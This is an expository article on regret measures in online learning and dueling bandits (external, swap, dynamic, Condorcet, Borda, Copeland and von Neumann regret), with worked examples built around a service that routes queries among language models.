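# External regret, dueling-bandit regret and the Plackett-Luce model in learning from human comparisons

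## Online learning and external regret

Regret measures how well a learner has done over a series of decisions. It is the difference between what the learner obtained and what it would have obtained under some standard of comparison, usually the single choice that turned out best over the whole series. *External regret* measures this difference in utility, the numerical value of each choice. But many systems that learn from people never receive utilities. A person reads two answers and picks the better one, so the system learns which answer won but not by how much. The literature on "dueling bandits" therefore measures regret in terms of the probability of winning such comparisons. The Plackett-Luce model connects the two measures by giving the probability of every ranking of a set of options as a function of their hidden utilities. Language model developers use it to train on human judgements,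 mostly in its two-option form, the Bradley-Terry model.

External regret is the older of the two measures. It belongs to online learning, the part of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions in an environment the learner does not know in advance. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) credits a 1957 paper by Hannan with showing that simple algorithms can drive external regret per decision to zero.

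### A service that routes queries

Suppose a service answers each user query with one of K language models. Each query starts a round, numbered t = 1, 2, …, T, in which the service picks a model and shows the user its answer. The models are the *arms* (or actions). The term "arm" comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. The answer that model a would give in round t has a utility uₜ(a), here a number between 0 and 1. The service may choose a model at random. Its *mixed strategy* pₜ lists the probability pₜ(a) of choosing each model a, and these probabilities add up to 1.

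*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of routing as a problem with K actions and d features that describe the prompt, and limits how much feedback the router may collect.

The difficulty of the problem depends first on the feedback. Under *full-information feedback*, the service learns the utility of every model's answer after each round. It would have to send each query to all K models and score every answer, including those the user never sees. Under *bandit feedback*, it learns only the utility of the answer it showed. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies this case. The service then has to send some queries to models that look mediocre, because it gets no data on models it never tries.

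In the *stochastic* setting, the utilities of each model follow a fixed distribution with an unknown mean. In the *adversarial* setting, they can be any numbers between 0 and 1. This covers deliberate opposition, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter, as well as ordinary drift. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants creative writing for a while and later turns to code or mathematics. A guarantee for arbitrary sequences of utilities also holds for stochastic ones.

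The learner has to randomise in the adversarial setting. Hartline proves this by supposing that the service follows a deterministic rule. An adversary that knows the rule can then give utility 0 to the model the service is about to choose and 1 to all the others, so the service earns nothing. With ten models, at least one receives no more than a tenth of the queries, so always choosing that model would have earned an average of at least 0.9 per round. "Follow the leader", which always picks the model with the best record so far, fails in this way. In the stochastic setting with full information, however, its regret stops growing after a while, as Seldin (2025) sets out in an exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

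All of this assumes that the service can obtain a number for each answer, which is often unrealistic when the numbers have to come from people. Liu and colleagues write that people find it much easier to compare or rank candidates than to give calibrated scores, and that some may not want to reveal their valuations. Seldin makes the same point about information retrieval systems. Numerical feedback is still the reference case because it shows what a learner could achieve with scores. Replacing scores with rankings can make sublinear regret impossible.

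### Definition and a worked example

Write gₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a) uₜ(a) for the utility that the learner can expect in round t. The external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [ uₜ(a) − gₜ ],

where the sum runs over all T rounds and the maximum over the K fixed arms. Some authors take the maximum over fixed mixtures of arms. The value is the same, because the total of a mixture is a weighted average of the arms' totals and cannot exceed the largest of them. Regret is *sublinear* if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. An algorithm with this property is a "no-regret" algorithm, a slightly misleading name, since its total regret usually keeps growing.

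Suppose the service has three models, A, B and C, and receives four queries. It ignores C and each time favours whichever of A and B did better in the previous round.

| Round | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Strategy (A, B, C) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.64 |
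| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | | 2.17 |

Model B has the highest total, so the regret is 2.6 − 2.17 = 0.43, or about 0.11 per round. B is the best fixed choice even though it gave the best answer only in round 2. A service that picked the best model in every round would have earned 3.3, and its external regret would be −0.7. The benchmark is modest because it compares the learner only with the best single model in hindsight, even when switching between models would have earned more.

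Regret does not change if all utilities in a round go up or down by the same amount. If the query in round 4 were easier and each model scored 0.1 more, every fixed arm would gain 0.1. The learner's expected utility would also rise by 0.1, because its probabilities add up to 1, so the difference would stay at 0.43. The same holds for any constant cₜ in any round, so external regret depends only on the differences between arms within a round. This is convenient when the feedback consists of comparisons, which don't reveal the common level. Liu and colleagues use this to set the utility of one arm to zero throughout.

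When people compare answers, the service has to show more than one. Let it show a set Sₜ of m answers in round t, and let its payoff be their average utility. The regret becomes

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [ uₜ(a) − (1/m) Σ uₜ(b) ],

where the inner sum runs over the arms b in Sₜ. If the service shows A and B in round 4, it earns (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45, which is 0.25 less than B alone would have brought. The same arm may fill several places. If the service draws all m places independently from pₜ, the expected average is exactly gₜ, and the expected regret against any fixed arm is the same as for a learner that plays one arm. The average is a convention, and a somewhat harsh one for this example: a user who reads both answers and keeps the better one loses less than the formula charges. It also means that where one model is clearly best in every round, a learner with sublinear regret must in the long run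 fill nearly all places with that model, at which point the comparisons stop being informative.

In the stochastic setting, researchers usually compare the learner with the arm that has the highest mean instead of the best arm in hindsight, and call the resulting measure *pseudo-regret*. Seldin explains why with an example in which the utility of every arm in every round is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. Every learner then has an expected total utility of T/2 and zero pseudo-regret. Its expected regret against the best arm in hindsight is still positive, because that arm is selected after the tosses for having the highest total of the K arms.

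### Multiplicative weights

The standard algorithm for full-information feedback is *multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge or exponential weights. Hartline traces it to papers by Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997). It has one parameter, the learning rate η > 0.

1. Give every arm the weight 1.
2. In each round, choose an arm with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
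3. Observe the utilities of all K arms and multiply the weight of each arm a by exp(η uₜ(a)).
4. Return to step 2 for the next round.

An arm's weight is the exponential of η times its total utility so far. With η = 1 and the utilities in the table, the service starts by choosing each model with probability one third. After round 1 the weights are e^0.9, e^0.6 and e^0.2, so the probabilities for round 2 are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. By round 4 they are 0.46, 0.42 and 0.13. The expected total over the four rounds is 2.09 and the regret is 0.51, slightly worse than the 0.43 of the service that always chose the previous round's winner and happened never to try model C. The algorithm's strength is a regret bound that holds for every sequence of utilities, and four rounds are far too few to show its benefit.

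The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at K. After T rounds, the sum is at least the weight of the best arm, exp(ηU), where U is that arm's total utility. The logarithm of the sum therefore rises by at least ηU − ln K.

In a single round the sum grows by the factor Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(η uₜ(a)). This is the average of exp(ηX) for a random quantity X between 0 and 1 whose mean is gₜ. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, bounds the logarithm of such an average by ηgₜ + η²/8. Over all rounds the logarithm rises by at most ηG + η²T/8, where G is the learner's total expected utility. Put the two estimates together and divide by η:

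U − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the external regret. A small η makes the first term large, since the learner then takes long to leave the bad arms. With a large η the second term dominates, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / T), and it gives

R(T) ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

For ten models and 10,000 queries, the learning rate is about 0.043 and the regret bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. A model whose total utility is 50 units higher than another's has about 8.5 times its weight. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of that number, so using a thousand models instead of ten would raise it from 107 to 186.

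No algorithm can do much better. In the coin-toss example, every learner earns T/2 on average. The best of K arms in hindsight earns more, and the excess approaches √(T ln K / 2) when K and T are both large. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds the excess is about 77, so the best possible guarantee lies between 77 and 107. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that the bound is tight for multiplicative weights. They also prove that regret is at least two thirds of that bound for a much larger family of algorithms, which may vary the learning rate over time or draw it at random.

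The service must know T in advance to use the tuned η. If it does not, it can use the rate 2√(ln K / t) in round t, for which Seldin gives a regret bound of √(T ln K), about 152 in the example.

### EXP3 and the price of bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, the service knows the utility of only one model, so it can't carry out step 3 of multiplicative weights. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) proposed EXP3, an algorithm that requires no statistical assumptions about the rewards. It fills in the missing utilities with estimates that are right on average, then runs exponential weights on the estimates.

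The simplest version works with losses, where an arm's loss is 1 minus its utility. If the learner plays arm a with probability pₜ(a) and incurs loss ℓ, it records an estimated loss of ℓ/pₜ(a) for that arm and 0 for the others. Suppose the service plays model B with probability 0.4 and B's utility is 0.7, so its loss is 0.3. The service records 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for B with probability 0.4, and 0 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.3, the true loss, because dividing by the probability compensates for the rounds in which the service does not play B. The method requires every arm to have a positive probability, which exponential weights always ensure.

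The estimates are correct on average but they fluctuate, and the fluctuation is what raises the regret. An arm with probability 0.01 can produce an estimated loss of 100. Hoeffding's lemma, which needs values between 0 and 1, no longer applies. Seldin uses a cruder inequality, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, and arrives at a bound with a different second term: η/2 times the sum, over rounds and arms, of pₜ(a) times the squared estimated loss. With full information each round adds at most 1 to this sum. With the estimates, an arm adds at most pₜ(a)/pₜ(a)² = 1/pₜ(a) when the learner plays it, and that happens with probability pₜ(a). Each arm thus adds at most 1 on average, and a round adds at most K. The best learning rate is now √(2 ln K / (KT)), and the bound on expected regret is

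E[R(T)] ≤ √(2KT ln K).

For ten models and 10,000 queries, this bound is about 679, or 0.068 per round. The same crude inequality gives 215 under full information, so seeing one utility instead of ten raises the bound by a factor of √10, a little over 3. The factor √K appears again in the results of Wei and colleagues, whose router can collect only a limited amount m of feedback. Up to logarithms, their regret is of order dT/√m with full information and dT√(K/m) with bandit feedback. When m is fixed, both grow in proportion to T, so the regret per query falls only with more feedback.

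Turning utilities into losses removes the need for added exploration. Auer and colleagues worked with rewards directly, and their version has to add a small amount of uniform exploration to the strategy. A reward raises the weight of the arm played, so the learner can settle too early on a mediocre arm because it keeps playing it. With losses, the weight of the arm played falls instead, which leads the learner to try the others. The rewards version also has a weaker guarantee, which Hartline gives as 2.63√(KT ln K), or about 1,260 in the example.

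Every learner has regret of at least order √(KT) in the worst case. If all arms have mean utility one half except for one, which is better by a small multiple of √(K/T), the learner can play each arm only about T/K times on average, which is too few to detect the gap. It therefore misses the better arm in a large share of the rounds and loses an amount of order √(KT) in total. EXP3's regret bound exceeds this limit by a factor of √(ln K), which a later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, removes.

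Stochastic utilities are easier to handle. UCB1 adds a margin to each arm's average utility so far and plays the arm with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the arm is played more. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best contributes pseudo-regret that grows only like (ln T)/Δ.

In practice, a router would look at the query before choosing a model, so the best fixed model is a weak standard for it. A stronger standard is the best of N rules, such as "code to model A, everything else to model B". The algorithm EXP4 applies the same technique, exponential weights, to the rules and has a regret of at most √(2KT ln N) against the best one. With N = 1,000 rules, K = 10 models and T = 10,000 queries, this bound is about 1,175, less than twice the bound for fixed models.

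### Swap regret and dynamic regret

External regret compares the learner with the best single arm played in every round. *Swap regret* measures how much more the learner would have gained by applying the best fixed replacement rule, such as "whenever I chose A, choose B, and whenever I chose B, choose A". In the table, this rule gains 0.43 on the weight the service put on A and 0.03 on the weight it put on B, so swap regret is 0.46, while external regret is 0.43. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because "always play B" is itself a replacement rule. Low swap regret is harder to achieve, but Blum and Mansour showed how to build an algorithm that achieves it from K copies of any algorithm with low external regret, one for each arm.

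*Dynamic regret* lets the benchmark change from round to round. The service in the table has a dynamic regret of 3.3 − 2.17 = 1.13 against the best model in each round. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, notes that a guarantee on dynamic regret is strictly stronger than one on ordinary regret. Such a guarantee is not always possible. If a fair coin decides in each round which of two arms is worth 1 and which is worth 0, the learner earns T/2 on average over T rounds, while the changing benchmark earns T. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on how much the benchmark moves. The usual measure is its *path length*, which *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) defines as the sum of the distances between successive comparators. If the benchmark never moves, its path length is zero and dynamic regret equals ordinary regret.

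### Regret in repeated games

The proof for multiplicative weights holds no matter where the utilities come from. They may depend on the choices of other learners, which links external regret to game theory. When several players play the same game T times, each has its own arms, and the utility of an arm depends on what the others do. If every player has sublinear external regret, the average of their joint mixed strategies over the T rounds approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*.

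A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of arms, one arm for each player. A mediator draws a combination and tells each player its arm. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player could raise its expected payoff by committing to a fixed arm before the draw while the others follow the mediator. Suppose two routing services share two models, A and B, each of which slows down when both services use it. A service earns 1 if the two choose different models and 0 if they choose the same one. If the mediator assigns A to one service and B to the other, choosing between the two assignments with equal probability, each service earns 1. A service that committed to either model in advance would choose the same model as the other service half the time and earn 1/2 on average, so it has no reason to commit. The two services' choices are correlated under this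 distribution, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently.

Low regret implies an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium almost by definition. A player's regret per round is the most it could have gained on average, over the T rounds, by always playing one arm. This equals the most it could gain by committing to one arm before a draw from the players' average joint play. If no player's regret exceeds R(T), no player can gain more than ε = R(T)/T this way, so the average joint play is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If two services with ten models each run multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds, ε is at most 0.011.

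The players' average play approaches equilibrium, but their strategies need not settle. For example, two services that swap models in every round, always avoiding each other, keep changing strategies, but their average play is the equilibrium just described. Coarse correlated equilibrium is also a weak notion, because it only ensures that no player gains by committing to an action before the draw. A player may still want to depart from the mediator's advice after hearing it. In a *correlated equilibrium*, no player wants to do that either, and average play approaches the set of these equilibria if all players have sublinear swap regret. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) calls external regret and its equilibrium too weak for many applications. Hartline describes games in which an opponent can exploit a learner that uses multiplicative weights, but not one with vanishing swap regret.

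Even so, the equilibrium result is a practical reason to prefer external regret to a measure based on winning probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove the result for learners that see only rankings, under conditions on how the rankings arise. They consider it unclear what existing dueling-bandit algorithms imply for games.

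## Regret measures in dueling and multi-dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner plays two arms in each round and sees only which one won. Yue, Broder and colleagues proposed the problem in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009; journal version 2012) for cases where payoffs have no natural scale or are hard to measure, such as the taste of food or the perceived quality of search results. Their main example is a search engine newly installed on a company's intranet. The engine has K retrieval functions and must find the one that works best on the company's documents. To compare two functions, it mixes their results into one list and treats users' clicks as votes.

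The routing service from the previous section becomes a dueling bandit if each user sees answers from two models and picks the better one. The lost utility can't be measured directly, so Yue and colleagues measure regret by counting how many users would have preferred the best model to the ones they saw.

### The preference matrix

The *preference matrix* P contains the probability P(i,j) that arm i beats arm j in a duel. Every duel has one winner, so P(j,i) = 1 − P(i,j), and an arm that duels itself wins with probability one half. In the stochastic setting, P is the same in every round and the results of different duels are independent. The learner doesn't know P and can estimate P(i,j) only by having arms i and j duel.

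Suppose the service has three models with the following matrix, where each entry is the probability that the row model beats the column model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | 0.5 |

The matrix could come from a population in which 51% of users rank the models A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. All users then prefer B to C, and 51% prefer A to both B and C.

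The *gap* Δ(i,j) = P(i,j) − 1/2 measures how far a duel between i and j is from a fair coin toss. It is positive when i beats j more than half the time. A's gap over B is 0.01 and B's gap over C is 0.5.

Yue and colleagues placed strong conditions on the matrix. The arms have a total order from best to worst, and if i is better than j and j is better than k, then the gap between i and k must be at least as large as each of the gaps between i and j and between j and k (*strong stochastic transitivity*), and no larger than their sum (the *stochastic triangle inequality*). The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. The matrix above violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C every time because A is better than B and B always beats C.

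### Strong and weak regret

Assume for now that everyone agrees which arm is best, and call it a\*. If the learner plays arms xₜ and yₜ in round t, its *strong regret* is the average gap between a\* and the two arms, added up over all rounds:

R_strong(T) = Σₜ ½ [ Δ(a\*, xₜ) + Δ(a\*, yₜ) ].

*Weak regret* counts only the better of the two arms:

R_weak(T) = Σₜ min{ Δ(a\*, xₜ), Δ(a\*, yₜ) }.

If A is the best arm in the matrix above, a round in which the service shows A and B adds 0.005 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. Yue and colleagues interpret the gap as the fraction of users who would have preferred the best arm, minus the half who would have done so if the arms were equally good.

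The names of these regret measures vary between papers. Yue and colleagues defined strong regret as the sum of the two gaps, which is twice the average. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues use the average in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (2024). Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul call the average "cumulative regret" in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) and reserve "strong" for the larger of the two gaps. These differences in definition alone can make the constants in published bounds differ by a factor of two.

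The appropriate measure depends on how a bad option affects the user. In the intranet example, the user gets one list that mixes the results of both retrieval functions, so a poor function pushes good results down the page. Strong regret fits this case. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, adds that it fits when a second good option improves the user's experience. Weak regret is more suitable when the user takes one option and ignores the other. Saad and colleagues give the examples of recommendation systems and online advertising, where a client who sees two offers and likes one is satisfied. Either measure could suit the routing service, depending on how long the answers are. A user who compares two short answers at a glance loses little from the worse one, but a user who has to read two long reports has wasted half the effort.

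A learner has zero strong regret in a round only if it plays the best arm against itself. Such a duel gives no information, so the learner incurs strong regret whenever it learns something. Under weak regret, it can keep the best arm in one place and use the other to explore without incurring regret. Total weak regret can therefore stay below a fixed limit however long the learner plays, whereas strong regret keeps growing. Strong regret is never smaller than weak regret, so an upper bound on strong regret is also an upper bound on weak regret. The remaining definitions in this section use the average of the two arms, as most of the literature does.

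### Condorcet and Borda winners

When arms have utilities, the best arm is the one with the highest total utility. A preference matrix allows several definitions of the best arm. The most common is the *Condorcet winner*, an arm that beats every other arm with probability at least one half. In the three-model matrix, the Condorcet winner is A. *Condorcet regret* is the regret defined above with the Condorcet winner as a\*.

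The *Borda score* of an arm is its probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from the other arms:

b(i) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ P(i,j), with the sum over all j other than i.

The *Borda winner* is the arm with the highest score. Here A scores (0.51 + 0.51)/2 = 0.51, B scores (0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745 and C scores (0.49 + 0)/2 = 0.245, so B is the Borda winner. If b\* is the highest score, a round in which the learner plays x and y adds

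b\* − ½ [ b(x) + b(y) ]

to its *Borda regret*.

A service that always shows A has no Condorcet regret, but its Borda regret is 0.745 − 0.51 = 0.235 per round. If it always shows B, it has no Borda regret, but its Condorcet regret is 0.01 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, these regrets total 2,350 and 100, respectively. Both grow linearly with the number of rounds, so an algorithm that is "no-regret" by one measure can fail by the other.

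The example is a small version of one that Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) give in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, where they argue that B should win. They suggest thinking of the arms as T-shirt designs and the duels as votes by users shown two designs at a time. One design beats each of the others by 51 to 49. Another loses to the first by 49 to 51 but beats all the rest every time. With ten designs, their Borda scores would be 0.51 and 0.94.

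The earlier example of a user population supports this view. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 49% of users. Condorcet regret does not measure how much worse off those users are with A. Always showing B and always showing C both incur a regret of 0.01 per round, because each loses to A with probability 0.51, even though every user prefers B to C.

Jamieson and colleagues also point out that the Condorcet winner is sensitive to estimation errors when some of its winning probabilities are close to one half. After 1,000 duels between A and B, B still has about a one in four chance of having won more. The Borda scores are much easier to tell apart. If A and B each play 100 duels against random opponents, the chance that A wins more than B is below one in a thousand.

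Still, there is a good case for A. Most users prefer it to B in a direct comparison, and a service that replaced A with B would overrule them because of how the two models fare against C, a third model that nobody needs to see. If the service dropped C, the Borda scores would be 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, and A would win by either definition. The Borda winner thus depends on which other arms are available.

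Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) emphasise in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that duplicates cause the same problem. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.75. A has the highest Borda score, 0.6 against 0.575 for B. If we add an exact copy of C, A's score stays at 0.6, but B's rises to (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 ≈ 0.63, making B the Borda winner. This is a practical concern for the routing service because a pool of language models can easily contain several near-identical versions of one model.

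In the Bradley-Terry model with fixed utilities, the Condorcet and Borda winners are the same, because the arm with the highest utility beats every other arm at least half the time and also has the highest Borda score. The two regrets can still differ in size, because Condorcet regret measures how an arm does against the best arm, while Borda regret measures how it does against the whole pool.

### Cycles

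A more basic objection is that a Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose 40% of users rank three models A, B, C, 25% rank them B, C, A and 35% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with probability 0.75, B beats C with probability 0.65 and C beats A with probability 0.6. Every model loses to another, so none is a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues note that a population's preferences need not be transitive even if each individual's are, as they are here.

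Such cycles turn up in data on search engines. Dudík and colleagues simulated users' clicks on the results of 136 simple ranking functions from a Microsoft web search dataset, and found that the share of random subsets of the functions with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in a related dataset. Brost, Seldin and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation*, had the same problem with data from the search company Yandex, and for most of their experiments on it they sampled sets of 200 ranking functions until they found one with a Condorcet winner. These results all come from simulated clicks on search results, so we can infer little from them about how often language models would form cycles, but they show that the assumption can fail without contrived preferences.

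An algorithm that relies on a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision if there is none. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, consider this risk unacceptable for companies that compare many ranking functions, because every comparison is a costly live experiment. They use the *Copeland winner* instead, which is an arm that beats the largest number of other arms. It always exists, though several arms may tie. If c(i) is the fraction of the other arms that arm i beats with probability above one half, and c\* is the largest such fraction, their regret for a round with arms x and y is

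2c\* − c(x) − c(y).

Half of this amount is the average for the two arms, in line with the other definitions.

If there is a Condorcet winner, which beats every other arm with probability above one half, it is the only Copeland winner, so this is a natural extension. But the Copeland score counts victories regardless of margin. In the first matrix A beats two models, B one and C none, so always showing B has an average Copeland regret of 0.5 per round, even though A beats B with probability only 0.51. If that probability fell to 0.49, B would become the Copeland winner and its regret would drop to zero. A learner can't keep Copeland regret low without first determining which arm wins each nearly even duel, which is why Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) remark in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* that the Copeland winner is only learnable if there is some minimum gap.

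In the cycle, each model beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners and the measure does not distinguish between them. Duplicates can also change the Copeland winners. If a second copy of A is added to the pool, C beats two models and every other model beats only one, so C becomes the sole Copeland winner.

### The von Neumann winner

Dudík and colleagues allow the winner to be a probability distribution over arms. A *von Neumann winner* is a distribution w that beats every arm at least half the time:

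Σₐ w(a) P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 for every arm b.

A von Neumann winner always exists. In a game where two players each choose an arm, the arms duel, and the loser pays the winner one unit, both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage and the value of the game is zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player therefore has a mixed strategy with an average payoff of at least zero, whatever the opponent does. Such a strategy wins at least half the duels on average, which makes it a von Neumann winner by definition.

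In the cycle the von Neumann winner plays A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.5. Against A, it wins with probability

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5,

and the same calculation gives exactly 0.5 against B and against C. Each weight is proportional to the gap between the other two models. C has the largest weight because the gap between A and B, 0.25, is the largest. C is also the model that keeps A in check. By contrast, the Borda winner is A, with a score of 0.575 against 0.45 for B and 0.475 for C.

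The regret measure that goes with this idea compares the learner with the fixed arm that would have won the most duels against the arms the learner played:

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ ½ [ Δ(a, xₜ) + Δ(a, yₜ) ].

Dudík and colleagues scale the matrix entries from −1 to 1, so their regret is twice as large. They state the definition for rules that choose an arm according to the context, such as the type of query. If a learner draws both arms from a von Neumann winner, no fixed arm has an expected advantage over it. In the cycle, a service that shows only A has a regret of 0.1 per round, because C would have beaten A 60% of the time. Under the conditions of Yue and colleagues, the measure is equivalent to theirs up to constant factors. Without those conditions, it can be much stricter than Condorcet regret, as the following table shows for a service that always shows the same model.

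| Regret per round | First matrix: A | B | C | Cycle: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Borda | 0.235 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| Copeland (average) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| von Neumann | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In the first matrix, the von Neumann winner is A, since a Condorcet winner that strictly beats every other arm is also the unique von Neumann winner. But the regret of showing C is 0.5 instead of 0.01, because B would win every duel against C.

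Dudík and colleagues prefer the von Neumann winner to the Borda and Copeland winners mainly because duplicates do not affect it. If the pool in the cycle contains two copies of A, they can share A's weight of 0.3 in any proportion and nothing else changes. They also object that a Copeland winner can lose to an arm that is not a Copeland winner. In their five-arm example, the fourth arm is both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner, but it loses to the first arm three times out of four. The von Neumann winner gives no weight to the fourth arm and equal probability to each of the first three.

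A von Neumann winner is a distribution over arms, which may not be what the user of the algorithm wants. A company that has to deploy a single model can't deploy 0.3 of A and 0.5 of C, and one that randomises will give users answers of different quality for no reason they can see. Beating every arm half the time is also a modest guarantee, since a distribution can do so without being anyone's favourite. In practice the distributions tend to be simple. Among more than a million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from the search data, no von Neumann winner used more than five arms, and the vast majority used one or three. In over 99.9% of cases the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner, so the disagreements in the constructed examples may be rare in data of this kind.

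### Preferences that change over time

If preferences can change, each round has its own matrix Pₜ, and a fixed Condorcet winner has to beat every other arm in every round. Saha and colleagues write that this assumption "makes little sense" in an adversarial setting, because it forces the adversary to keep favouring the same arm. The assumption fails even for the user from the previous section, who first wants creative writing and later code. If one model writes better stories and another writes better programs, neither wins in every round.

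Borda scores adapt more easily. Saha and colleagues compute the score bₜ(a) of each arm from the matrix of the round and compare the learner with the arm that has the highest total:

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ [ bₜ(a) − ½ ( bₜ(xₜ) + bₜ(yₜ) ) ].

This is the formula for external regret with two arms per round and Borda scores in place of utilities. The maximum exists for any sequence of matrices. Saha and colleagues also describe a drawback. The feedback in a round shows which of two arms won, whereas the regret depends on how both would have done against every other arm. To find the arm with the highest Borda score, the learner may have to keep playing arms that it has already identified as bad. In the first matrix, duels between A and B would never reveal that B has the higher score. The service has to show C, and each duel between B and C adds 0.25 to the Borda regret. As a result, Borda regret grows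 faster with the number of rounds than the regret of an ordinary bandit.

One can also keep the Condorcet winner as the benchmark but let it change between rounds. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) measures dynamic regret against each round's Condorcet winner or Borda winner. The Condorcet version still requires every round's preference matrix to have a Condorcet winner. If a cycle leaves a round without one, that round's regret is undefined.

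Suk and Agarwal also show that the two benchmarks belong to one family and differ in how they weight opponents. They define a *weighted Borda score*, the probability that an arm beats an opponent drawn from some distribution over the arms. With equal weights, this is the ordinary Borda score, except that they include the arm itself among its possible opponents, which multiplies all differences between scores by (K − 1)/K. With all the weight on the Condorcet winner, an arm's score is its probability of beating that winner, and the resulting regret is Condorcet regret. The Borda weights are known from the start, but the learner has to discover the Condorcet weights because the winner is initially unknown.

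The von Neumann regret of Dudík and colleagues also remains meaningful when the matrix changes, with Pₜ in place of P. However, its benchmark depends more on the learner's choices than the Borda benchmark does. The best arm in hindsight is the one that would have beaten those choices most often, so two learners facing the same users may be compared with different arms.

### Sets of more than two arms

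A *multi-dueling bandit* plays a set of m arms in each round. Brost and colleagues introduced the name for the comparison of search engines, where *multileaving* mixes the results of many ranking functions into one list in the way that interleaving mixes two. In their version the learner may choose a set Sₜ of any size and sees a noisy result for every pair of arms in it. They assume a Condorcet winner a\* and define regret as the average gap of the arms in the set:

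R(T) = Σₜ (1/|Sₜ|) Σ Δ(a\*, b),

where the inner sum runs over the arms b in Sₜ. When the learner plays two arms, this is strong regret.

When the regret in each round is the average gap of the arms played, comparing many arms at once is attractive. Suppose there are ten arms, which form 45 pairs. A learner that plays two arms at a time needs 45 rounds to see each pair once, and its average regret per round is the average gap of the ten arms. A learner that plays all ten together gets the same 45 results in one round, with 1/45 of the total regret.

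This calculation assumes that an arm's chance of beating another does not depend on which other arms are in the set. Brost and colleagues discuss why it might. Users seldom look beyond the first page of results, which typically has ten places. If more than ten ranking functions share the page, some won't get their top suggestion onto it, and the clicks no longer reflect their quality. Brost and colleagues call this effect distortion. In all but one of their experiments, the benefit of parallel comparisons outweighed the harm from distortion. A person comparing ten long answers might have similar trouble.

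In *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017) fix the number of arms played each round at m and allow the same arm to appear several times. They sum the gaps instead of averaging them because in many applications each arm played incurs its own loss. In medical treatment, one of the settings they have in mind, giving an inferior treatment to five patients or in five sessions does five times as much harm as giving it once. For a fixed m, the sum is m times the average, so both measures rank learners in the same way. The choice matters when the learner controls the size of the set. In the example with ten arms, playing all of them at once instead of in pairs reduces the summed regret by a factor of 9 and the average regret by a factor of 45.

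Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *Dueling Bandits*, again define regret as an average over the arms played, and let the learner play at most m different arms. The regret is zero only if the learner plays the best arm alone. Du et al. also mention clinical trials, in particular on the recovery of motor function, where doctors find it hard to score a patient's response but can rank the patients. A ranking of m patients gives all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise results.

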